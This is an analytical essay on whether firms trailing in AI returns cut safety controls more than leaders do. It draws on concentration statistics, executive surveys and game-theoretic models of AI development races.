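# Do Uneven Returns from AI Push Firms That Fall Behind to Relax Safety Controls?

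## What the claim says and how it could be wrong

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI), and businesses that buy it, try to prevent harm by testing systems before release, restricting what the systems may do and having people check the results. These precautions cost money and slow firms down. If a few firms pull ahead and collect most of the profit from AI, the firms behind them have a motive to cut precautions to catch up. Do they act on that motive, and do they cut more than the leading firms do?

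Suppose a large insurer begins settling simple claims in minutes with an AI system, and its profits rise. A mid-sized rival buys a similar system, but its rules require an employee to read every claim the system flags for rejection, and the employees cannot keep up. Customers keep leaving for the larger insurer, so the smaller company's board decides to drop the human review until it has caught up.

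Insurers increasingly use AI to handle claims, according to *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a consultation paper from the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial authorities. The *OSFI-FCAC Risk Report*, by two Canadian financial regulators, draws on a December 2023 survey in which about a quarter of insurers named underwriting or claims management among their top uses of AI. The regulators warned that firms slow to adopt AI may struggle to respond if the technology disrupts their industry.

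The mid-sized insurer is a laggard, meaning a firm clearly behind others in its market on a stated measure, which may be returns, capability or market share. Its rival is a leader, meaning a firm at or near the front on the same measure. The human review is a safety control, meaning any test, limit, review, monitoring or human sign-off that is meant to prevent harm and takes time or money. A firm relaxes a control when it removes, weakens or skips it, or when it fails to build one that it had promised or that its peers treat as standard.

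The insurer is also an AI deployer, a company that uses AI models, usually bought from others, in its own products or work. An AI developer trains the models, and a frontier developer trains the most capable ones. It is not always clear whether the developer or the deployer is responsible for a safety control. The French developer Mistral publishes its models as open weights, which anyone can download and adapt. The *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a report card from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, gave Mistral an F. Mistral replied, in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), that the enterprises using its models can build in the controls their context requires. On that view, a safeguard missing at the developer does not necessarily count as relaxed. But this holds only if deployers do build the controls,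 and a deployer in the insurer's position has its own motive not to.

### The claim in four links

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) set out the general argument in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, while working at OpenAI. If one company speeds up by spending less on safety, its expected place in the race rises and everyone else's falls, which gives the others a reason to cut safety spending too. This can become a race to the bottom, in which each firm lowers its safety because others do or may, though all would prefer that none did. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) give the current version in the *International AI Safety Report*, where they argue that a developer that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors.

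Both are arguments about competition as such. The claim about laggards is narrower, and it needs four things to be true together:

- A few firms take most of the returns.
- A laggard believes that its gap is costly and will last.
- Relaxing controls buys the laggard speed or savings.
- Laggards do this more than leaders.

Returns from AI may not end up concentrated in a few firms. *Artificial Intelligence* (Barr, 2025), a speech by the US Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, describes two possible futures. In one, AI mostly helps people with the work they already do, and productivity gains spread widely. In the other, breakthroughs benefit a subset of firms, which may dominate their markets and crowd out competitors, although their advantage could shrink if the technology became cheap and widely available. The second future resembles a winner-take-most market, where a small lead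 in quality or timing brings a much larger share of the returns.

Even in such a market, a firm that has fallen behind has to believe that the gap will hurt it and persist. The belief matters even if it is wrong, because a board acts on what it expects. The usual reason for alarm is first-mover advantage, the extra return a firm gets from releasing or adopting before its rivals. Askell and colleagues trace this advantage to patents and secrecy, customers who find it costly to switch, and early access to scarce hardware, data and talent. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), falling behind competitors is probably the most salient threat to survival for many AI firms, while rare liability losses are a distant worry. By contrast, an insurer that expects to buy the same claims system at half the price next year has much less reason to hurry.

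A control may also slow a firm less than managers think. Askell and colleagues assume that money spent on responsible development adds less to speed than money spent elsewhere, and that the firm has already cut anything with a worse return, but this need not hold. The Financial Stability Board describes a large international insurer whose underwriters took a business day to prepare a preliminary assessment in simple cases and two to three days in complex ones. An AI system now drafts the assessment in about 45 seconds, and the underwriting team reviews the draft. A competitor that dropped human review to match that speed would be removing a control that the faster firm had kept.

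The comparison with leaders is the most important part of the claim, because without it the claim is just the familiar one about competition. It is also hard to observe. In a race to the bottom every firm ends with weaker controls, and in Askell and colleagues' account the firms finish in much the same positions as if none had relaxed its controls. Testing the claim therefore requires evidence of which firms relaxed their controls first, not just where they ended up. In theory, the two kinds of firm can behave differently. In one pattern of play in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a model of two profit-maximising AI firms, the follower always races while the leader may pause.

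### Four tests for any case

Each link gives a question to put to a firm that someone offers as an example.

1. Was the firm behind? This needs a named measure, since a firm can lead in capability and trail in revenue, and the gap has to predate the change in the control.
2. Did it think the gap costly? Board papers, internal messages and statements to investors from the time are worth more than interviews after something has gone wrong.
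3. Did it relax a control to catch up? The control has to have existed, or the firm must have promised it, or its peers must treat it as standard. The decision also has to connect to speed or cost. A check that failed because nobody knew how to run it does not qualify.
4. Did leaders behave differently? Answering this takes evidence on the same control, at the leading firms, over the same period.

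The imaginary insurer was behind, thought the gap was costly and dropped a control to close it. The example leaves open whether its rival behaved differently. The rival may have dropped its own human review a year earlier, and that may be how it got ahead.

### Other explanations for the same facts

Competition may loosen controls at leading firms as well as at those that fall behind. Some of the best data come from vehicle inspection. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* covers 28 million emissions tests at more than 11,000 facilities. Facilities with more competitors passed vehicles at higher rates and were more likely to lose customers whose vehicles they failed. In *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets with Externalities*, Barahona, Montero and Skorin (2026) found that misreporting in Chile began as soon as competition did. When a new station opened, the chance that an older vehicle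 passed rose by nearly 10 percentage points at established stations, which were not firms that had fallen behind.

*Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?* describes a general mechanism behind such results. When misconduct cuts costs, competition drives down prices and owners' incomes, which makes owners less willing to pay for good conduct. In the long run, growth and higher incomes may push the other way. Barr sees a similar risk in finance, where nimbler firms outside banking may push all institutions, including regulated ones, to use AI more aggressively. The inspection data are a loose guide to AI, though, because car owners usually want a lenient test, while customers whose claims a machine has rejected want a careful one.

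Leaders may relax the most, because they deploy the most and have more controls to cut. The Future of Life Institute found that even the industry's leaders in safety practice, among them Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, were retreating from earlier commitments, though it still graded those three above the other six companies. A firm can therefore have better controls than its rivals and still be the one removing them. Cutting controls may even be what puts a firm in front. In the laboratory race in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), unsafe moves carried players forward faster. Winners tended to play unsafe more often than losers, although an exploratory analysis also linked falling behind to more unsafe choices.

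A firm that falls behind might also choose not to rush, because later entrants can use the front-runner's research, learn what the market wants and act once the rules are clearer. Askell and colleagues cite work arguing that these advantages often outweigh those of going first, and they accept that a race to the bottom is less likely in those cases. The mid-sized insurer, for example, could wait for its rival to find out which claims the system gets wrong.

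Bad management may also cause a company both to fall behind and to neglect its controls, without either one causing the other. The Financial Stability Board lists overlooked problems, badly calibrated risk management and employees' use of unauthorised AI tools among the consequences of poor governance. A badly run company that has fallen behind could therefore be mistaken for evidence that falling behind leads firms to relax their controls.

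Finally, firms that fall behind may still profit from keeping their safety controls. Drug makers compete hard on time to market but rarely race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible reason is that regulation, liability and market forces have made companies bear more of the cost of their own failures. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), AI lacks these pressures because approval rules are minimal or absent for most uses, liability law is underdeveloped, and customers struggle to judge how safe a system is. Bengio and colleagues are more guarded and write that existing law does apply to AI companies. But they add that harms are hard to trace to particular design choices, and that responsibility is spread across developers, application builders, deployers and users.

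Liability may also deter some firms more than others. Askell and colleagues observe that companies may give too little weight to catastrophes that would cost more than they could ever pay. It takes less damage to exceed what a small laggard could pay than what a rich leader could. Liability could therefore keep leaders careful while laggards are still tempted to relax safety controls, in which case the claim about laggards and the idea that safety pays would both be partly right.

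These accounts predict different sequences of events.

| Explanation | What the records should show |
|---|---|
| Laggards cut controls to catch up | Controls weaken after a firm falls behind, while the leaders' controls hold |
| Competition loosens everyone | Leaders and laggards loosen together when rivals enter |
| Leaders relax most | Cuts come earlier and more often at the front |
| Laggards wait and learn | Trailing firms adopt later, with their controls in place |
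| Poor management causes both | Controls were weak before the firm fell behind, and stay weak if it recovers |
| Safety pays | Laggards keep their controls, above all where liability or customer scrutiny is strict |

The strongest evidence would come from a shock that changed a firm's rank for reasons outside its control, such as a rival's sudden breakthrough. If the firm's safety controls weakened within a few months and the leader's did not, bad management would be a poor explanation, because the quality of a firm's management seldom changes that quickly.

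### Why one accident proves little

Public cases tend to start with an accident, and an investigation then finds that the company was trailing its competitors. But nearly every firm in a winner-take-most market is trailing, so this pattern can appear even if falling behind has no effect on safety. If a market has two leaders and eight laggards, all with the same yearly chance of an accident, on average four in five accidents will happen at laggards. Leaders also do more business, which gives them more chances to have an accident, so a fair comparison needs a rate per unit of use. It also needs to include the firms that never make the news, both laggards that kept their controls and firms of any rank that dropped theirs without having an accident.

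Motives are also hard to establish. After a crash, investigators find old emails about deadlines and competitors that seem to explain why the company cut corners, but companies that never had an accident have similar emails. If the documents predate the accident, a single case can still show that managers saw they were behind, feared the gap and dropped a safety check to close it, but it cannot show that the leading firms kept their checks.

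A full comparison of airlines can lead to a very different conclusion than a single crash would. Peter Madsen of Brigham Young University studied all large US commercial airlines from 1990 to 2007. Accidents were most frequent among airlines that were hitting their profit targets and less frequent among those well below or well above them, according to Dawn's *Less safety conscious firms* (2015). In The Daily Universe's *BYU study finds link between airline profitability and risk* (2012), Madsen said that accident risk fell by 7 percent with a move of 10 percent away from the target in either direction, and called the effect very small. Anyone who had started from a crash at a loss-making carrier would probably have concluded that losses make accidents more likely. There is some support for that conclusion too, because lower profits went with more accidents between 1957 and 1986, particularly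 at smaller carriers.

Madsen measured an airline's distance from its own target rather than from its rivals, and counted accidents rather than safety controls, so the study cannot settle whether firms that fall behind relax their controls. But it does raise the possibility, which the four links leave out, that pressure on safety is greatest when a goal is just within reach. If so, a firm slightly behind the leader might relax its controls more than one with no hope of catching up.

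## How unevenly the returns from computing and AI are spread

The claim depends first on a few firms taking most of the returns. This is hard to test on AI alone, because most companies began using generative AI only after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, and its effects are still hard to find in their accounts. Earlier computing, which has a much longer record, favoured large and productive firms, though more gradually than the phrase "winner-take-most" suggests.

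### Sales moved towards the largest firms

*The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2020) used US Economic Census data from 1982 to 2012 to measure the share of each industry's sales that went to its four largest firms. It covered 676 narrow industries in six broad sectors, and the average share rose in every sector.

| Sector | Average share of sales at the four largest firms | Average rise every five years (percentage points) |
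|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | 43% | 1.0 |
| Utilities and transportation | 33% | 1.1 |
| Finance | 28% | 1.8 |
| Wholesale trade | 25% | 0.8 |
| Retail trade | 22% | 2.3 |
| Services | 14% | 0.8 |

The top four firms' share of sales rose fastest in retail, by about 14 percentage points over thirty years. But most industries were still far from being dominated by a few firms. In services, for example, firms outside the top four made about 86 percent of sales.

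The trend may also have slowed. *No, Monopoly Has Not Grown* (Atkinson and Lage de Sousa, 2021), a think-tank report that opposes a radical overhaul of antitrust policy, found that the average top-four share rose by just 1 percentage point between 2002 and 2017. But *100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration* (Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann, 2022) found that the largest 1 percent of US corporations had been increasing their share of assets and sales for a century. Concentration rose most in industries that invested heavily in research and information technology.

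Autor and colleagues think sales shifted to the most productive firms, which they call superstars, because globalisation and online price comparison made it easier for customers to switch. They consider weaker antitrust enforcement unlikely to be the main cause, because Europe saw similar trends under stricter authorities and the industries that became more concentrated also grew more productive. Technology could also concentrate sales if it helps big firms more than small ones. Their example is Walmart, which built systems for tracking supplies and inventory that smaller competitors arguably could not have afforded to copy.

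Bessen (2020), in *Industry Concentration and Information Technology*, tested that idea on proprietary software, which firms develop for their own use. Firms spent about $250 billion a year on it. Because firms that are already growing can afford more software, Bessen used instrumental variables, a method that relies only on differences in software use that come from a source other than growth. On these estimates, proprietary software accounts for most of the rise in US industry concentration since 1980, and the top four firms in each industry benefited disproportionately. Brynjolfsson, Jin and Wang, in *Information Technology, Firm Size, and Industrial Concentration*, similarly concluded from firm-level census data that heavier use of information technology goes with larger firms and more concentrated industries, and that the effect is probably causal.

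### The most productive firms pulled away

A firm can keep its market share for years while its rivals become much more efficient. Andrews, Criscuolo and Gal (2016), economists at the OECD, measured this gap in efficiency with company data from 24 countries. In each industry and year, they called the most productive 5 percent of firms the frontier and all the others laggards. Their "laggards" therefore include far more than the firms clearly behind their rivals.

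Between 2001 and 2013, labour productivity grew by 2.8 percent a year at frontier manufacturers and 0.6 percent at the rest. In services the figures were 3.6 and 0.4 percent, so over twelve years productivity rose by about 53 percent at frontier firms and about 5 percent at the others. Andrews and colleagues found that frontier service firms had gained market power, which can raise measured productivity through higher prices, but that this accounted for less than a third of the widening gap in how efficiently firms used their labour and capital.

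Because they redrew the frontier each year, the top firms of 2013 may not be the same as those of 2001. The gap between the groups can widen even while individual companies move between them. This matters because the claim about laggards depends on a firm believing that its own gap will last.

Lagging firms did not catch up, although standard growth theory predicts that they should because they have the most to copy. Andrews and colleagues offer two reasons. The first is winner-take-most competition in services such as programming and telecommunications, where frontier firms gained market share and the top 2 percent pulled ahead of other frontier firms. The second is that new methods stopped spreading. Overall productivity did worst in the industries where the gap between leaders and laggards widened most, which suggests that the leaders' success does not fully explain the gap. The gap also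 widened more where regulation limited competition. Andrews and colleagues estimate that extensive liberalisation of service markets might have prevented up to half of the increase, so the technology alone did not determine how far laggards fell behind.

### Why size helps

Software and AI models usually pay off only if a firm also has the right complements, such as well-kept data, trained staff and reorganised work. Many of these cost about the same whatever the size of the business. Suppose an insurer must spend $20 million putting its old claims records in order before an AI system can use them. That is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for an insurer with revenue of $10 billion, and 4 percent for one with $500 million. Large firms can also afford more failed projects, and they usually have more data to begin with.

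Some complements to AI, such as a firm's internal records, are not for sale. *From the firm- to the application-level* (Castellacci, 2026) describes how the accounting and consulting firm KPMG bought an AI assistant from the software company SAP in 2025 and connected it to KPMG's own records of past software migrations, including 200,000 pages of internal documentation. Coding errors fell by half, and consultants reported saving about ninety minutes a day. Competitors that buy the same assistant would still lack KPMG's records.

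Know-how is just as hard to copy. The OECD's *The best versus the rest*, a later edition of Andrews, Criscuolo and Gal's work, suggests that a new technological wave may have begun, in which early adopters are learning things that others don't yet know. Much of that knowledge is tacit, meaning people learn it by doing the work and have trouble writing it down.

Complements also affect whether relaxing safety controls would help a firm that has fallen behind. Dropping checks on the assistant's output might save a consulting firm some reviewers' wages or let it start using the assistant a few months earlier, but it would not give the firm a good archive, which is the main source of KPMG's advantage. Cutting controls makes more sense when the controls themselves hold a firm back, as with the imaginary insurer whose employees could not read rejected claims fast enough.

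### Who has gained from AI so far

Large firms also gained most from earlier AI investment. In 2024, Babina and colleagues used the AI skills of companies' employees to measure how much each company had invested in AI. They found that investment raised growth, mainly through new products, and that the gains were concentrated in larger firms, according to the summary in Agyekum (2026), *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?* Castellacci's review of more recent research reports that adoption is low and concentrated in large, young and already digitalised firms, and that the effects on productivity are positive on average but still limited.

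*How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) matched customer records for ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's workplace product, to the financial accounts of US public companies to see which ones adopted it. The median adopter had revenue of about $2.3 billion, against $0.2 billion for the median non-adopter. Companies in the top 5 percent by revenue were 9.8 percentage points more likely to adopt, and the pattern held within industries. Firms that had built up more spending per employee on administration, research and software by 2021 were also more likely to adopt later, as one would expect if complements matter.

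Among firms that had the product, though, larger ones used it less per employee. The researchers work for OpenAI or were its paid contractors, and a company they counted as a non-adopter may have been using a competitor's model. Their data also measure who bought the product and how much they used it, not who made money with it.

Yu, Fleming and colleagues (2026) come closer to measuring returns in *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*. They collected the passages about AI from the annual reports that 510 large US companies filed between 2016 and 2025, and had a language model, GPT-5-mini, score each company's adoption from 1 to 5. By 2025, 11 percent had the top score, meaning AI was deeply embedded across the business, while 18 percent did not mention adopting it. Technology companies made up about two-thirds of the firms with the two highest scores.

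Deeper AI adoption did not go with higher revenue per employee, but that measure stays flat when a company's sales and workforce grow together. Yu and colleagues estimate that technology firms with the deepest adoption had over a third more employees than they would have had with little or no AI, though they suspect that size leads to adoption more than the reverse. In either case, a leading adopter could be taking a larger share of its market without an increase in revenue per employee.

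Profit margins differed more. Among technology companies, they averaged 17.4 percent at the deepest level of adoption and 14.4 percent at the lowest. Outside technology, margins were nearly 3 percentage points lower than before adoption during the pilot phase, and about 13 points higher once AI was deeply embedded. The 13-point figure is tentative because it comes from only 19 firms. Profitable companies may also be better able to afford AI.

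The dip in the middle, if it is real, matters for the claim about laggards. Yu and colleagues explain it by the fact that a company pays for data systems, software and reorganisation before it sees the savings. A firm that starts late would then see its margins fall just as the early adopters' margins rise. Its managers would be looking for savings, and the wages of people who check an AI system's work are an easy cost to cut.

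### Three-quarters of the value, or no effect at all?

The consulting firm PwC interviewed 1,217 senior executives, mostly at large listed companies, about the revenue and efficiency gains they were seeing from AI. It concluded in *Three-quarters of AI's economic gains are being captured by just 20%* (2026) that 20 percent of the companies had captured 74 percent of the economic value.

This means that each leading company had gained, on average, about eleven times as much as each of the others. If 100 companies together gained $100 million, the top 20 would share $74 million, or $3.7 million each, and the other 80 would share $26 million, or $325,000 each.

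The results in *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) seem quite different. Working with central banks, the researchers surveyed executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia, mostly between November 2025 and January 2026. About 69 percent of the firms used AI, but 89 percent reported that it had not affected their productivity over the previous three years, and more than 90 percent reported no effect on employment. The average productivity gain over the three years was 0.29 percent.

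Both results can be true, because PwC describes how the gains are divided, while Yotzov and colleagues mainly show how small they still are for a typical firm. A small total can be shared very unevenly. If 89 percent of firms have gained nothing, all of the productivity gains are at the remaining 11 percent, which is even more concentrated than in PwC's survey. The gain at those firms would average about 2.6 percent.

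The surveys also covered different firms and measured different things. PwC's executives came mainly from large listed companies, where AI use is most common. Yotzov and colleagues aimed for samples that represent whole economies. They defined productivity as sales per employee, which would miss the benefit to a company that used AI to win more business and hired people to handle it. They also used broad categories and counted every gain above 5 percent as 7.5 percent, so a 30 percent gain would enter the average at a quarter of its true size. This method works for describing the typical firm, but if a few companies have pulled far ahead, it will understate their lead.

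PwC's figure has its own weaknesses, most of which push it upwards. PwC sells advice on AI, and it warned in the same release that the gap would probably widen unless companies changed their approach. The figures rest on what executives said about their own companies. The top fifth of any list ranked by results will also hold more than 20 percent of the value, even if the ranking partly reflects luck or overconfident answers. If PwC added up gains in dollars, some of the difference would reflect differences in company size. The 74 percent is therefore better evidence that the gains are uneven than of how uneven they are.

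Executives' estimates of their gains from AI may generally be too high. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, surveyed nearly 750 finance executives, who reported that AI had raised labour productivity by 1.8 percent on average in 2025. The researchers also calculated the gain from the executives' answers about how AI had changed revenue and employment, and found only about 0.8 percent in skilled services such as finance, and about 0.4 percent in manufacturing, construction and low-skill services. They think this is probably because better quality and extra output take time to show up in revenue, but overoptimism would produce the same pattern.

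Spending on AI is even more uneven than the reported gains. The median firm in this survey expected to invest $35,000 in AI in 2026, while the mean was $8.3 million, about 237 times as much. Mean revenue, by comparison, was only about 76 times the median. Many small firms had not invested in AI at all, which pulls the median down. Among firms that did invest, the smaller ones spent somewhat more per employee than the large ones.

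### What firms expect

The gains from AI so far may be too small to worry firms. A typical executive in the survey by Yotzov and colleagues would see no effect at their own firm and usually none at their rivals, if those rivals answered honestly. But boards plan for the next few years, and the same executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent on average over the following three years, nearly five times the gain of the previous three.

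Respondents also expected future gains to be uneven. About 60 percent expected no effect at their own firm, 25 percent a gain of up to 5 percent, and 12 percent a gain of more than 5 percent. Yotzov and colleagues count the smaller gains as 2.5 percent and the larger ones as 7.5 percent. On those values, the most optimistic fifth of firms would account for about 72 percent of all expected gains, close to PwC's 74 percent. The 72 percent figure counts every firm equally, but larger firms expected larger percentage gains, so the gains would probably be more concentrated in money terms.

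Still, 37 percent of firms expect to gain, while at most 11 percent have gained so far. If those expectations are right, the returns will reach more companies even as the gap between the top and the bottom grows. A lagging firm's reaction would depend on whom it compares itself with, because its gap with the market leader would widen while its gap with the typical competitor might change very little.

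The survey also asked executives only about their own firms, so it doesn't measure their expectations for rivals, which matter most here. An executive who expects AI to do nothing for their own firm would give the same answer whether they expected it to help a competitor a great deal or to help no one in the industry. They would have a strong reason to hurry in the first case and none in the second.

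Share prices give some idea of what investors expect. Yu and colleagues compared companies' stock-market value with the book value of their assets. This ratio was about 13 to 15 percent higher for technology firms that had adopted AI than for those that had barely adopted it, after controlling for the year and for lasting differences between firms. Most of that premium disappeared when they compared firms within the same sector and year. Investors seem to have been rewarding the technology sector as a whole more than the deepest adopters within it. If they expected a few leaders to take nearly all the gains, the premium within the sector would probably have been larger.

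Investors can also reward firms for appearing to keep up. Yu and colleagues mention Allbirds, a shoe company whose shares rose by more than 600 percent after it announced that it would rebrand as "NewBird AI". A manager who saw this might reasonably conclude that appearing late to AI hurts a firm's share price, whether or not the technology raises productivity.

### The companies that build AI

Spending is far more concentrated among companies that build AI infrastructure than among those that use it. Yu and colleagues studied more than 500 firms over ten years and found that the surge in technology companies' capital spending came from fewer than half a dozen firms over two years. For 2026, Google planned to spend $175–185 billion, about twice its 2025 total. Meta planned $115–135 billion, up from about $72 billion, and Amazon planned around $200 billion. The three companies' plans total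 roughly $500 billion, about twice the yearly investment in proprietary software that Bessen linked to rising concentration. The comparison is rough because capital budgets also pay for things other than AI.

Most companies cannot spend on this scale to build the largest systems, but those that can are not certain to earn the returns. A company can spend $100 billion on data centres and still lose its customers to a cheaper model. Being behind can also look costly at one point and prudent a few months later, as it did for Apple. Yu and colleagues describe Apple as widely seen to be behind on AI, and it spent much more cautiously than its peers. Its shares fell in June 2025, when investors found its AI announcements underwhelming, but they held up better than those of several rivals when fears of an AI bubble hit around the turn of the year.

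Some evidence suggests that an established developer can keep its customers and sell them more. Chatterji and colleagues found that the amount of text ChatGPT Enterprise produced grew about sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026, and roughly fourfold among organisations that had already adopted it by June 2025. This could give a developer that signs up customers early an advantage over one that arrives a year later. However, more text does not always mean more revenue, and heavy users can still switch to another product.

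Concentration among AI developers also does not necessarily lead to concentration among the companies that buy from them. Yu and colleagues found no consistent link between AI adoption and capital spending, and suggest that most firms rent AI from a supplier instead of building it. By renting, a small insurer can use the same model as a large one without paying for a data centre. Developers that fall behind cannot rent a model instead if they want to stay at the frontier, because the model is the product they sell.

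## What models of a technology race predict for the firm behind

Suppose two developers are each about to release a new AI model. Customers will switch only to a model that beats the best one already on sale, which scores 100, so a model that scores lower earns nothing. The leader expects to score 105 and the laggard 95. Both use safety controls that keep the standard deviation of their scores to 2 points, so about two-thirds of results land within 2 points of the expected score. Without the controls, more faults would slip through and each expected score would fall by 2 points, but the standard deviation would rise to 10.

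| | Chance of beating 100 with controls | Chance without controls |
|---|---|---|
| Leader | 99% | 62% |
| Laggard | 0.6% | 24% |

With its controls in place, the laggard needs a result 5 points better than expected, which is 2.5 standard deviations and almost never happens. Without them, it needs a result 7 points better than expected, but that is only 0.7 standard deviations. Dropping the controls makes the laggard's product worse on average but its chance of success about forty times higher. If the leader dropped its controls, it would no longer have a near-certain win. This fits the exploratory finding by Fernández Domingos and Han that players who fell behind made more unsafe choices.

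The laggard has no motive to drop its safety controls if the firms share the returns in proportion to their scores. If every point is worth $1 million, the laggard expects $95 million with its controls and $93 million without them. The chance of a lucky result no longer makes up for the lower average, so neither firm gains by dropping its controls.

Many controls mainly slow a firm down, which changes the result again. Suppose that dropping them adds 2 points to each firm's expected score and leaves the standard deviation at 2. The laggard's chance rises from 0.6 to 6.7 percent, and the leader's from 99.4 to almost 100 percent. A firm that expected to score 99 would gain far more, because its chance would rise from 31 to 69 percent. As with Madsen's airlines, the pressure is greatest on a firm that is just short of its goal. Sharing the returns would not remove the pressure, since each firm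 would earn an extra $2 million by dropping its controls.

Which version applies depends on the control. A limit on how much a trader may bet reduces variation in results, while a two-month review before release slows the firm down. Even relaxing a control that reduces variation may not give the laggard a useful gamble. Skipping a test, for example, mostly adds bad surprises, because an undetected fault does not make a product better than its designers expected.

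### A close follower makes the leader less safe

The example leaves out the cost of an accident. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, include it in a model of several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. The race works as follows:

1. Each team has a fixed capability, which is how fast it could develop AI if it took no precautions.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1.
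3. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins.
4. The winner's safety is the probability that its AI works as intended. Otherwise there is a disaster.
5. A successful winner gets 1, and a disaster gives every team 0. If another team succeeds, the losers get 1 minus their "enmity", which measures how much they mind losing.

Enmity ranges from 0, where a team does not care who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A winner-take-most market raises enmity because coming second is worth little.

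Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities. Call the leader's safety *s*, its lead in capability over the second team *Δ*, and the enmity *e*. To overtake, the follower must set its own safety just below *s* − *Δ*, and its expected payoff is then about *s* − *Δ*. If it lets the leader win, it expects (1 − *e*)*s*. Overtaking is therefore not worthwhile as long as

*s* − *Δ* ≤ (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* ≤ *Δ*/*e*.

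The leader's payoff rises with its own safety, so it chooses the highest level that does not tempt the follower. That level is the lead divided by the enmity, *Δ*/*e*, capped at complete safety.

With an enmity of 0.5 and a lead of 0.2, the leader's safety is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60 percent. If the lead shrinks to 0.1, the chance of disaster rises to 80 percent. With a lead of 0.5 or more, the leader can be completely safe and still win.

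The follower does not try to win, because the extra risk would cancel the gain. But it has to stay close enough to threaten the leader, or the leader could take more precautions. In the example with a lead of 0.2, the follower's safety level is about 0.2, half the leader's. Only the leader's cuts to safety affect the chance of disaster, though, because only the leader finishes. Someone who examined only the finished AI would conclude that leaders cause the danger and might miss the follower's part in it.

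The follower in this model cannot gamble as the laggard in the worked example does, because luck plays no role and the team with the higher score (capability minus safety) always wins.

Armstrong and colleagues find that weaker teams choose less safety when each team knows only its own capability, which gives more support to the claim about laggards. With two teams and an enmity of 1, a team's safety is half its capability, so a team with a capability of 0.4 chooses a safety level of 0.2 and one with 0.8 chooses 0.4. The stronger team still wins, so disasters are most likely when every team is weak.

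The race can be more dangerous when teams know more about their capabilities. For two teams with an enmity of 1 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, the chance of disaster is 50 percent if neither team knows either capability. It rises to 67 percent if each team knows its own capability, whether or not it also knows its rival's. When both capabilities are known to both teams, halving the enmity lowers the chance to 42 percent.

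*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) uses the same model to study one way of sharing the returns. Every developer promises to give part of any enormous profits to good causes. The promise makes winning less valuable compared with losing, just as lowering enmity would. Suppose developers pledge half their profits and consider the donations 40 percent as bad as a disaster. An enmity of 0.5 then has the same effect as one of about 0.31, and a leader with a lead of 0.2 raises its safety from 0.4 to 0.64.

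### Why fewer firms can mean less risk

Concentrated returns and a small number of competitors often occur together, but they can have opposite effects on safety. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. Spending on speed improves a firm's chance of building AGI first, but it leaves less for preventing a catastrophe that would hurt every firm.

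When more firms compete, each spends a larger share of its resources on speed. If the industry's total resources stay the same, dividing them among more firms therefore speeds up development and raises the risk of catastrophe when AGI arrives. Merging firms can lower that risk even if the merged firm collects most of the returns.

With enough firms, the race continues even when each firm expects AGI to do it more harm than good. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a firm that drops out would still suffer if a rival caused a catastrophe, so it may as well stay in and hope to win.

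Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on safety depends on the same cutoff. When there are few enough firms that each still expects to benefit from AGI, more resources can also make it safer, because firms can spend on both speed and safety. Above the cutoff, more resources make AGI more dangerous. Limits on computing power could therefore make AGI less safe in a market with few competitors.

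These results are about how many firms are racing, not which of them is behind. But they suggest that a market with one dominant developer and one distant follower could be safer than a market with six close rivals, even though its returns are less equal. Armstrong and colleagues' result about the size of the lead also suggests this.

### Releasing early, or letting a rival go first

A firm can also relax a control by releasing a product before it has finished testing. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models this choice for two identical firms over two periods. A firm that releases its AI product in the first period finds out at once whether the product is safe. If it is unsafe, the firm withdraws the product and pays for part of the harm. A firm that waits can test its product privately and, if it finds nothing wrong, release the product in the second period.

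If only one firm releases early and its product proves safe, its first-mover advantage lets it keep more than half of the market after the other firm enters. The two products' risks may also be correlated, because developers tend to use similar methods and underlying models.

Suppose a safe product earns $100 million per period for a firm with the market to itself, and an unsafe one costs the firm the same amount. An early mover keeps 75 percent of the market, the correlation between the two risks is 0.5, and testing catches every unsafe product. Choi and colleagues' formulas then give these results:

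| Chance that a product is unsafe | Expected first-period loss from releasing alone | Expected value of a head start | What the firms do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | $4 million | $8.9 million | Both release early |
| 55% | $10 million | $8.2 million | Both release early or both wait |
| 60% | $20 million | $7.0 million | Both wait |

The chances of harm are high because the example sets a firm's liability at only one period's profit. With a larger liability, the same pattern would appear at lower chances of harm.

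In all three rows, the firms' combined earnings would be highest if they tested first. At a 52 percent risk, they release early anyway because the head start is worth more than the expected loss. Each firm would release early whatever its rival did, so the result is a race to the bottom.

At 55 percent, a firm would not release early on its own, because it would lose $10 million to gain $8.2 million. But if its rival releases early, the two firms split the market and its losses, so joining in costs only $5 million and denies the rival its head start. Each firm therefore does what it expects the other to do. When both release early, Choi and colleagues call it a race to the bottom driven by "fear of missing out". This can happen whenever a head start is worth between half and all of the expected loss. If it is worth less than half, both firms wait, as they do at 60 percent.

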